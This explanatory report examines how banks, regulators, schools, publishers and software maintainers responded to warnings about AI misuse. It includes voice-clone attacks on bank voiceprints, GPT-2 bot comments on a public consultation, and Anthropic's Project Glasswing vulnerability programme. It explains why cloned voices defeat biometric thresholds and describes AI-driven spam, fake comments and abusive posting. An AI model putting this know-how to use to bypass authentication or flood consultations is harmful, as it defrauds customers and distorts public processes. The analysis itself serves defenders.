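The threshold is necessary because nobody says a phrase the same way twice, and telephone lines add noise. A low threshold lets in more impostors, while a high one turns away more genuine customers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) limits both errors for government services that use biometrics, which recognise people by bodily or behavioural traits. An impostor may pass at most once in 10,000 attempts, and the system should reject the right person less than 5% of the time.

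The first of those figures describes a stranger who makes no effort to sound like the customer. A cloned voice imitates what the software measures, so the better the clone, the closer its chance of passing comes to the real customer's 95%. Even a mediocre clone may be enough, because NIST's rules allow five failures in a row before the system must impose a delay. If a clone passes on 30% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

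Raising the threshold for a voice match doesn't solve this, because it rejects more customers with colds or bad connections, and a good clone may score higher than they do.

The passphrase used to offer some protection against recordings, because a thief who had taped a customer chatting could not play back "My Voice is my Password" unless the customer had happened to say it. A voice generator can say any typed phrase in the customer's voice. The customer can hardly change their voice afterwards, as they could a leaked password. NIST notes that biometric traits are not secrets, because other people can often get them online or without consent.

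### Voice Engine and the tools already on sale

In February 2023, Joseph Cox of Vice used an AI copy of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. This was thirteen months before OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, on 29 March 2024, and urged banks to phase out voice authentication. Cox had recorded five minutes of his speech and uploaded it to a free ElevenLabs service that anyone could use. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that he could see his balance and recent transactions. He had to make some adjustments before it worked, and he had an advantage over a real attacker because he could record as much of the victim's speech as he liked.

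In a study from two weeks before the preview, Pindrop found that fraudsters were also using synthetic voices to get through the automated checks at the start of a call (Mitchell, 2024, *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication*). Pindrop sells voice security to call centres and so had an interest in the finding, but its account fits what Cox had shown was possible.

So a bank that first heard of voice cloning from OpenAI had no warning period left. It did get advice from a leading AI developer that was specific enough to act on, and the 15-second sample showed how little audio an attacker would soon need.

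OpenAI held back only Voice Engine's ability to copy a voice of the user's choosing. The same model already produced the preset voices in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's announcement. The payments news site PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had planned to give the voice-copying tool to as many as 100 developers, but cut the number to about 10 after hearing from policymakers and others. These partners had to get the original speaker's consent. One of them, a hospital group, restored a young patient's voice using a video made for a school project.

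OpenAI also said that any widely released tool of this kind should verify that speakers are knowingly adding their own voices, and should refuse voices too close to those of prominent people. These precautions are sensible, but they don't prevent misuse of a competitor's product.

In August 2025, sixteen months later, OpenAI still had not released the cloning tool, according to *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that July that restraint at one company offered little protection. *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he told a Federal Reserve conference that the technology existed whether or not OpenAI released it, and that someone with bad intentions was going to release it.

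### What regulators told banks

Three American authorities addressed the problem in the sixteen months after the preview. None of them ordered banks to stop using voiceprints.

The New York Department of Financial Services came closest to repeating OpenAI's advice. In a letter dated 16 October 2024, it recommended that the companies it regulates avoid authentication by text message, voice or video, according to a summary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence*. But the letter created no new requirements, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A bank could therefore keep using a voiceprint system if it decided that its other checks were good enough.

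NIST went further, though for different institutions. The August 2024 draft of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* set the same accuracy limits for voice as for other biometrics. The final version, published in July 2025, forbids voice comparison but still allows faces and fingerprints alongside a physical device. NIST therefore added the ban between five and sixteen months after OpenAI's preview. It gave no separate reason next to the rule, so OpenAI's warning may have contributed, or NIST may have responded to a risk that was by then widely known. The standard covers government services, and banks are not required to follow it, though private companies often do so voluntarily.

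Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, was more cautious in the speech that described the Ferrari case, which he gave in New York in April 2025. He said that banks' identity checks often use voice and that these "may become vulnerable" to generative AI, although Cox had got into his account more than two years earlier. Barr wanted banks to add facial recognition, voice analysis and checks on customers' behaviour to catch deepfakes, and to look harder at who was receiving large or unusual payments.

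Altman was much blunter in July 2025, at the same Federal Reserve conference. Lichtenberg reports that Altman was terrified to learn some institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorize moving a lot of money. "AI has fully defeated that," he said. His interviewer, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, replied only that this might be something they could think about partnering on, sixteen months after the recommendation was made.

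### What banks did

Some banks did the opposite of what OpenAI advised. In May 2024, within about two months of the preview, Bank of Ireland announced that it would invest more than €34 million in its telephone and customer systems. Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions* reports that the plan included new voice authentication, which the bank expected to improve fraud protection and shorten waiting times. The bank must have been preparing a project of that size long before March, and by then it would have had contracts and budgets to undo. In August 2026, AIB was still inviting customers to enrol in voice authentication.

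The best available survey is American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, which polled 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in March and April 2025. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and adjusted their processes. Another 47% were preparing for them, and 20% had no formal plan. At national banks, 47% had already made changes.

That is a fair amount of activity a year after the preview, but the answers are hard to connect with OpenAI's request. The survey covered deepfakes in general, including fake identity documents and video calls, and "adjusting processes" could mean dropping voiceprints or holding a training session. The executives who had changed something had also been attacked, and those attacks are at least as likely to have prompted the changes as any announcement.

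The two banks American Banker names were keeping or considering biometrics. Stearns Bank used them at login, along with other identity checks and alerts when a customer's device changed, and its director of digital banking argued against abandoning biometrics altogether. Bankwell was "actively evaluating" biometric products. No bank seems to have said publicly that it dropped voiceprints because of OpenAI's warning.

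Banks have kept voiceprints partly because of their customers. According to Fortune (2025), voiceprints became popular more than a decade ago as a service for wealthy clients because they spare the caller a string of questions. Barr observes that the most valuable targets often have the most recordings of themselves online, and may also be the clients who most dislike extra checks. A bank that drops voiceprints annoys these clients immediately, while the fraud it is trying to prevent might never have happened anyway.

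### The companies that sell voice authentication

Several suppliers left the speaker-recognition business. AWS closed Amazon's Voice ID to new customers on 20 May 2025 and ended support a year later. Google removed its equivalent, Speaker ID, from its website in July 2025. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's help site, Microsoft Learn (2025), told a developer that the company would retire its Speaker Recognition service at the end of September.

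Money and strategy, rather than OpenAI's advice, explain a good deal of these departures. In 2025 Mitchell described voice authentication as a marginal product for all three companies. It needs a lot of hands-on work with each customer, which doesn't suit businesses that sell standard software. Matt Smallman, a consultant Mitchell interviewed, thought cloning had made it easier for Amazon and Google to leave, since a break-in would embarrass the supplier and synthetic speech was getting harder to detect.

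Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon referred customers of its voice biometrics service to Pindrop, another voice biometrics company. A bank that followed this recommendation would have changed supplier but still verified customers by voice.

Microsoft then returned to voice identification. On 12 August 2026 its *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) told business customers that its call-centre software would let callers identify themselves by voice, with general availability planned for 15 September. A second notice the next day set a public preview for 31 August. Both notices presented the feature as a way to increase security, although Microsoft's partner OpenAI had called two years earlier for an end to such checks for bank accounts.

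Microsoft offers one-time passwords and personal questions alongside the voice check but describes them as optional, so each company seems free to verify callers by voice alone.

### Voice as one check among several

People who defend voice authentication mostly accept that it is no longer enough on its own. They argue that a bank should combine it with a code, a known device and the customer's usual behaviour, and that software has become better at detecting synthetic speech. Stearns Bank argues along these lines, as did Mitchell in 2025.

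A voice check adds much less to such a combination when the attacker has a clone of the customer's voice. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting past a bank's PIN check. If a thief without a clone passes the voice check once in 10,000 attempts, adding it cuts the chance of success to one in 200,000. If the thief has a clone that passes 80% of the time, the chance falls only to 4%. The defenders are right as long as most thieves don't use a clone, but that becomes less likely as cloning gets cheaper, and a bank that counts voice as a full second factor will overestimate its security.

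These figures also assume that beating one check doesn't help with the other. That may not hold, because fraudsters in Pindrop's 2024 study had used synthetic voices to change customers' email and home addresses. A criminal who changes the email address may then receive the one-time password meant to stop them. A bank that keeps voice checks for convenience should at least not accept them as authorization to change the other checks.

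Checking for synthetic speech is a separate test from comparing voiceprints. Amazon's product gave each caller a second score, from 0 to 100, for how likely the voice was to be fake, as AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* explains, although Smallman thought Amazon and Google lacked the synthetic speech detection that leading banks needed. Detection works less well on ordinary calls than in the laboratory. Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, write that noise, compression and distortion on the line commonly reduce accuracy. They work for a company that sells fraud detection, so they have no obvious motive to understate what such tools can do. They recommend using detection as one layer of defence, and report that many banks still see voice fakes as an emerging threat.

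An imperfect detector is more useful to a bank than to a school. If the software wrongly flags a customer, staff can ask for another proof of identity, which adds a minute to the call, but a wrongly flagged student may face a disciplinary hearing.

Mitchell's 2025 article gives a better reason for caution about OpenAI's advice. Mitchell sees the biggest danger from cloned voices in calls to customers, where a criminal poses as bank staff and talks a vulnerable person into revealing a password or approving a payment. Removing voiceprints does not prevent this fraud. Going back to passwords and security questions may even make it easier, because a frightened customer can read out a password or answer the questions. It is harder to talk someone into handing over a registered phone or a security key. Smallman called it a missed opportunity that telephone companies did not give businesses the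 data to check which device was really calling.

### Public consultations

US federal agencies must invite public comments on many proposed rules, and most take them through a website. Before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, gave the clearest demonstration of its misuse. He wrote a program that generated comments with the model and submitted them to a consultation on changes to Idaho's Medicaid programme. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes his results.

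Between 26 and 30 October 2019 the program submitted 1,001 comments, 55.3% of the 1,810 the consultation received. Many were relevant, discussing the number of people who would lose coverage or the cost to the government, and some recounted invented personal experience. Weiss then trained 108 people recruited online on easier examples and asked them to tell his comments from real ones. They were right 49.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. He told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

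The experiment supports Zelikman's argument from earlier that year that GPT-2 was most dangerous in short texts with little room for contradiction. It doesn't show that fake comments would have changed the decision. An agency must answer significant arguments however many people make them, and it isn't supposed to count comments as votes. But officials and journalists do count them, and a large number of objections can be politically useful.

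Weiss recommended tests that separate people from programs, such as the CAPTCHA puzzles on many websites. In June 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. It suggested that agencies consider checking that a human is submitting each comment, mark or separately store comments they know a computer wrote, and let people request the removal of comments falsely submitted in their names. These recommendations were not binding.

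GPT-2 was one of several reasons for the recommendations, and probably a lesser one. A month earlier, New York's attorney general had reported that nearly 18 million of some 22 million comments in a 2017 consultation on internet regulation were fake. The people behind them had used templates and lists of names, without a language model. Still, the Conference acted seventeen months before ChatGPT's release, earlier than most institutions that dealt with machine-written text.

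A CAPTCHA may stop a program from submitting a thousand comments, but not a campaign that gets a thousand people to click a button and send text a model has written for them. This gap in the defence was easier to overlook in 2021. In 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 comments against proposed limits on gas heaters, and its board rejected the limits. The Los Angeles Times later reported that opponents had run the campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for such work, and that some of the supposed senders denied having written. The proposal had plenty of real opponents, so it is hard to know how much the comments affected the vote.

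### Schools and universities

Schools had less warning than banks. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it named four misuses, and cheating on homework was not among them. A headteacher who read the announcement carefully would therefore have had no particular reason to change an essay assignment.

The problem was foreseeable from the technology itself. GPT-3 could write a passable school essay, and from November 2021 people in most countries could sign up to use it without waiting for approval. But when ChatGPT appeared a year later, the usual protection was still plagiarism software, which compares an essay with existing texts. A newly generated essay has no original to match. Many universities had also moved exams out of the exam hall during the pandemic and not moved all of them back.

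Schools and universities began responding within weeks of ChatGPT's release. New York City's public schools blocked it on their networks and devices in January 2023, then dropped the ban in May, when the schools' chancellor admitted that it had come from "knee-jerk fear". The block didn't cover students' phones at home, where they write most of their essays. Several leading Australian universities announced more supervised and handwritten exams for 2023. Others bought detectors, but Liang's experiment on non-native speakers soon exposed problems with them.

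Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023 after calculating how many papers it could wrongly flag as AI-written. The university had run 75,000 papers through Turnitin's software the year before. At the 1% false-positive rate the company claimed, about 750 of them would have been wrongly flagged.

Changing the assessment itself took longer. In 2025 the University of Sydney began sorting its assessments into "secure" ones, which students complete under supervision, and "open" ones, in which they may use AI. Under this system, the university stops policing homework and relies on the supervised assessments to show what students know. This is probably the most consistent version of the approach, and it requires rooms, invigilators and money. Meanwhile, American universities were buying more blue books, the stapled booklets for handwritten exams. The Wall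 Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales had risen over two academic years by 80% at the University of California, Berkeley, and by nearly 50% at the University of Florida.

Surveys suggest that students adopted generative AI faster than schools changed their rules. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, polled 1,041 undergraduates for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* and found that 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. This use includes asking for an explanation of a concept, so most of it may have been within the rules. About three-quarters thought their university would notice AI in their work, which may have deterred some of them whether or not they were right.

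American schools were further behind. In *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), the research organisation RAND reported that 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI. Only 34% of teachers knew of a policy on AI and academic honesty. More than two years after ChatGPT's release, many schools still had no rules, even though writing them would have taken little effort.

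### A limit on scientific papers

Scientific publishing also relied on the effort of writing. arXiv, the server where many researchers post papers before peer review, could keep its checks light as long as a paper took weeks or months to write. By September 2026 it was receiving 40,363 submissions a month, about twice as many as two years earlier, and its moderators complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month and described the rule as a stopgap.

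Times Higher Education reported that submissions then reached a record 42,152 in October. Because October is a day longer than September, the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The limit may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to be sure. A prolific group can still spread its papers among several submitters, and the limit restricts a productive human author as much as someone posting a model's output. The limit also came almost four years after ChatGPT, when moderators already had the extra papers in their queue.

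## Software flaws: what early access to Claude Mythos Preview led to

Defenders can't stop using software, so if AI makes its flaws easier to find, they have to find and repair them before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for this purpose. It found flaws much faster than people could repair them. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and it knew of repairs for 629.

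### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic announced the programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Each partner used the model to find flaws in its own code, fixed them, and sent the fixes to its customers as ordinary software updates. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that one fix can protect many people because many other organisations rely on the first partners' software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries from 2 June, some of them in industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare.

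Anthropic also searched open-source software for flaws. It started in February with an early version of the model, two months before the announcement, and had scanned more than 1,000 projects by late May. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and could have let a criminal run a fake banking website that looked perfectly genuine. The library's developers have since fixed it.

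For about the first five weeks, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had changed this rule to let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source developers and the public, provided they disclosed flaws responsibly. The earlier secrecy may have kept unrepaired flaws from attackers, but it also prevented outsiders from learning how the partners were coping.

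After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla's figure is the most useful of these because it includes only flaws that were fixed.

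### How long the warning period lasted

The public warning period began on 7 April, but when it ended depends on what counts as a comparable model in general use. As of 2 June, Anthropic had not released a model of this class to the public because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so customers must have had them by then.

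Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November versions as the same model with two sets of rules. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against hacking, while organisations must apply for Mythos. If Anthropic released the June versions on similar terms, the public got a comparable model about two months after the announcement, but one less able to help attackers.

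| What counts as wide availability | Date | Length of warning |
|---|---|---|
| A public model with safeguards, apparently Fable 5 | Between 2 and 12 June 2026 | About 2 months |
| An open-weight model, by AISI's usual lag | August to November 2026, by estimate | 4 to 7 months |
| Other companies' models, by Anthropic's June forecast | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 months |

Two months is the right figure for a company that was waiting for a public tool to scan its own code. The longer estimates are more relevant to attackers, who need a model that will carry out malicious requests.

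Daniel Stenberg's account suggests that much of the warning was out of date when it came. He leads development of curl, a program for transferring data that has over 20 billion installations, including in phones, cars and servers. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl in the eight to ten months before Claude Mythos Preview scanned it. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) saw no evidence that the new model found flaws to any higher degree than those tools, and he called the hype "primarily marketing".

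He acknowledged that he had tested it on one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there was less for it to find. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic accepted that public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The April announcement therefore came late as a warning about ordinary bugs, but it was a much more timely warning about turning flaws into attacks.

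### From a suspected flaw to a safe computer

A flaw in an open-source project usually goes through five steps before users are safe from it:

1. The model searches the code and produces a candidate, meaning a suspected flaw.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem and rates its severity.
3. Anthropic or the firm reports it privately to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software.
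4. The maintainers write a repair, called a patch, and publish it.
5. People who run the software install the patch.

Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for the first four steps on a dashboard, which it started in May.

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
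| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No count | No count |

By November Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports. It sent 3,225 of them directly, without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for this. The other 1,862 came from the work of the outside firms, which had confirmed 6,009 flaws. Some of the remaining confirmed flaws were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says many were real and had not been reported because it and the firms, like the maintainers, lacked the capacity to keep up.

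Between the two dates, Anthropic added about 91 candidates and 21 reports a day, and learned of about 3 patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch, even if nobody found another one. This estimate is rough because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to notice the change.

In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because it was still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period, and it expected many more soon. By November, maintainers had known about the 1,596 flaws in the May count for at least five months. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed only about 40% of them.

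Patches protect users only once installed, but nobody has published a figure for how many users have installed them. Anthropic warns that the patches it counts may not be widely installed. Publishing a patch can make users less safe until they install it, because attackers can use it to find the flaw.

### The dispute over the figures

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, has followed Project Glasswing since April and is one of its most persistent critics. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". He also traced to Anthropic 442 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws, or about 0.5% of the year's entries. Attackers had used two of the 442 flaws.

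Several different numbers are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 217 | Flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger |
| 442 | CVE entries that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic |
| 629 | Reported open-source flaws with a patch that Anthropic knows of |
| 271 | Flaws that Mozilla fixed in one Firefox release, as a partner repairing its own code |

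Timing probably explains much of the gap between 217 and 629. Anthropic names a flaw's project in the ledger only when the disclosure period ends, often about 45 days after a patch, but it can add the patch to the dashboard total without revealing anything. But in September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted a similar mismatch, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and suspected poor record-keeping. Anthropic could settle the question by explaining how the two totals relate.

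Garrity's total also leaves out nearly all of the partners' work on their own products. Mozilla's 271 repairs in a single release exceed the ledger's total for all open-source projects combined. There is no public count of repairs across all the partners, only Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 serious flaws found, so the partners' repairs might outnumber the open-source ones by a wide margin or only a moderate one.

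His argument about duplicates is weaker. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, but he takes the ledger's more than 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic was withholding them. Duplicates did inflate earlier totals, and three totals fell in the November update for this reason, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers.

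The low number of exploited flaws, two out of 442, also doesn't show whether the project mattered. Garrity takes it as evidence that the flaws were of little use to attackers, but the number would also be low if the project had achieved its purpose of repairing flaws before attackers used them.

His criticism of the 94.2% "true positive rate" is stronger. That rate is the share of checked findings that the outside firms considered real. It includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix, so it is a poor guide to how many reports were worth a maintainer's time.

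VulnCheck has a commercial interest in its own counts, and Anthropic has at least as strong an interest in the project looking successful, but both sets of figures show new findings far outnumbering new patches. Between early September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings. Over about the same time, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard 208. Even using the dashboard's figure, there were more than 50 new findings for each new patch.

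### Why patching is slow

Writing the patch is often the quick part of fixing a flaw. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, though that figure presumably left out flaws that nobody had patched yet. Customers of Claude Security, a product for scanning a company's own code, used a less capable public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could change their code as soon as they agreed on the problem.

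Open-source projects usually depend on volunteers, who have to understand each flaw report, decide whether the flaw is dangerous, test a fix, write a public notice and prepare a release, often in their spare time. By late May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

curl's maintainers have described this in unusual detail. In the spring of 2026 Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. He signed the contract, and weeks went by without access. In the end somebody else ran the model on curl and sent him the results on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed with one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already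 explains, and one was an ordinary bug.

By 12 June the project had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, five more than a week earlier. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, added that an outside engineer, presumably working with OpenAI's models, had just spent a week on the code and reported another 22 issues. The team had so far confirmed one as a vulnerability.

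The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for July. Stenberg thought this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and the team returned rested. He knew of no attack that had resulted, though he admitted it was too early to be certain. The pause took up a month of the warning period, but a longer queue of reports would harm the project less than losing its maintainers.

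The most serious report came on 15 September, four months after Stenberg had dismissed the hype. Luna Tong at Anthropic had found the flaw using an early version of a new scanning service. The curl team rated it high severity, a level it had given only two other flaws since 2021. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and earlier posts, the team confirmed the flaw within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks and published the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less serious flaws. Stenberg judged that a successful attack would have been extremely difficult.

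Disagreement about severity also takes up maintainers' time. Garrity found that, among flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. People use these ratings to decide what to repair first, so they still have to set priorities themselves if a model rates almost every flaw high or critical.

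Reports can also arrive too late to be useful. Garrity found 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In June VulnCheck had warned that other researchers with AI tools would find many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog, and that attackers might too. This risk is the best argument for reporting faster, but maintainers have asked for fewer reports.

On 26 October curl stopped handling most flaws confidentially. Researchers must now report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and only more serious reports stay private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use a minor flaw before users get the fix, but he saw no other way for the team to keep up.

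### Money, shared tools and the opt-in scanner

Anthropic and others tried to relieve the pressure. In May the company partnered with Alpha-Omega, part of an industry coalition called the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort and process bug reports. Cisco, a Glasswing partner, published the specification for its code evaluation system so that other defenders could build something similar.

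In August Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported. The credits presumably pay for using Anthropic's models. They can help a project test code or draft patches, but they don't pay for volunteers' time.

The same article describes a way to widen access without handing over the model. Business customers could have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code but received only its findings. This gives defenders most of what they need without letting attackers question the model directly.

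Large organisations could also have their own staff run the model and pass its findings to the volunteers, but small projects have no such staff. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the foundation's security and tooling teams scanned 230 of its code repositories with Mythos 5 over three days in August. The teams then sent the findings to the projects through the foundation's usual channel, and repairs were under way when they wrote.

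On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that want reports without waiting for a human check. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of its over 29,000 candidate flaws by then. Enrolled projects receive an initial batch of reports, with instructions for reproducing each flaw and sometimes a proposed patch, followed by further scans. The 90-day deadline doesn't apply to these unchecked reports, and projects can pause the reports.

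Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that professional testers examined 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged 85 good enough to report under Anthropic's normal policy, found that 11 were genuine but already known or repeated, and rejected one. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as those written by people, or sometimes better.

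curl's results were less impressive. On 5 November the maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. They accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not even bugs, and one report recommended a change that would have created the very problem it warned about. The two tests covered different material, because the 97 sampled findings were all rated high or critical and almost all of curl's were rated low. curl had also recently raised its own standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

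In 41 of the 45 cases there was something to fix, so the reports improved curl. But 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them, and he said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and want to go further. Sending unchecked reports saves time for Anthropic and its six firms but leaves the checking to maintainers. Some maintainers prefer this to waiting, but it doesn't give projects more people to write patches.

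### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a server without a password. The researchers who found the flaws used models from OpenAI and Google, so the discovery did not come from Project Glasswing.

*PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) quotes the BBC's Joe Tidy, who said that researchers had worried about one of the problems as a theoretical weakness in 2024 but could not work out how anyone would attack it. With AI models, researchers found a way. Maintainers with long queues often put off fixing a flaw because nobody can see how to exploit it, and doing so is riskier after PHP2Shell.

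The researchers had planned to disclose the flaws together with a patch, but details reportedly leaked first. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the patches arrived on 21 October. During those four days, website owners knew at most that something was wrong and had no patch to install. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, and banks in Japan went offline.

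| October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | First attempted attacks |
| 21 | PHP's developers publish patches |
| 22 | Cloudflare has counted millions of attempts; German, Dutch and Japanese officials know of no success |
| 26 | Attacks have worked on a researcher's decoy servers; no reports of mass exploitation |
| 28 | Reports of 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government |

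Limiting access is a burden on everyone who needs the site, but it can work within hours and requires no knowledge of the flaw. It may have helped keep the number of successful attacks low, but the flaws may also have been hard to exploit. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency considered them harder to use than people had feared. The large number of attempts shows that attackers were interested.

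The situation had worsened by 28 October. According to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026), hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, the devices that control traffic in and out of a network, after attacks on targets in four countries. The number was small compared with millions of attempts, but a careful intruder can do a lot of damage without a mass attack. Many servers also ran outdated versions of PHP, so publishing the patches did not end the danger.

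### Early access for the US government

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which AI developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. The framework would give one defender, the government, regular advance warning, whereas Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners itself.

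Events that month looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government was running a licensing system in practice.

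Outsiders know very little about how officials have used the AI testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that the administration would not release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether early access has led any agency to repair a system or warn a software maintainer.

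Thirty days would be useful for testing a model and restricting access to the most exposed government systems, but it is very little time to repair software that other people maintain. The curl team took 29 days to fix its one serious flaw, even though it confirmed the report within hours and rushed the release, and users still had to install the new version.

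## When the predicted misuse came, and whether the warnings caused the preparation

Attackers began trying to exploit PHP's flaws four days before there was a patch. By contrast, the misuses that OpenAI predicted for GPT-2 in February 2019 each took between three and just over five years to come to light, and machine-written spam took about six to become common. A developer that announces a capability today can expect openly available models to match it within about two to seven months, before most laws or technical standards could be ready.

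### The four misuses OpenAI predicted

OpenAI had listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing as possible misuses. It is hard to date when these began because AI text carries no reliable mark, so the first known case is only the first that was detected or admitted. Max Weiss's comments to the Idaho consultation predate every case below, but they were an experiment.

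Abusive posts came first. In June 2022, as a stunt, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely downloadable model, on the politics board of the website 4chan and let it post there thousands of times, often in the racist language it had learned. In July 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University described a commercial case, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency websites. They found it because some accounts had posted the chatbot's refusals, with the words "as an AI language model", without anyone reading them, so a more careful operator would probably have escaped notice.

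| Misuse | First well-documented case | Time since February 2019 | Sign that it was common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive or faked posts | Kilcher's stunt, June 2022; the Twitter network, July 2023 | 3 years 4 months; 4 years 5 months | No good estimate |
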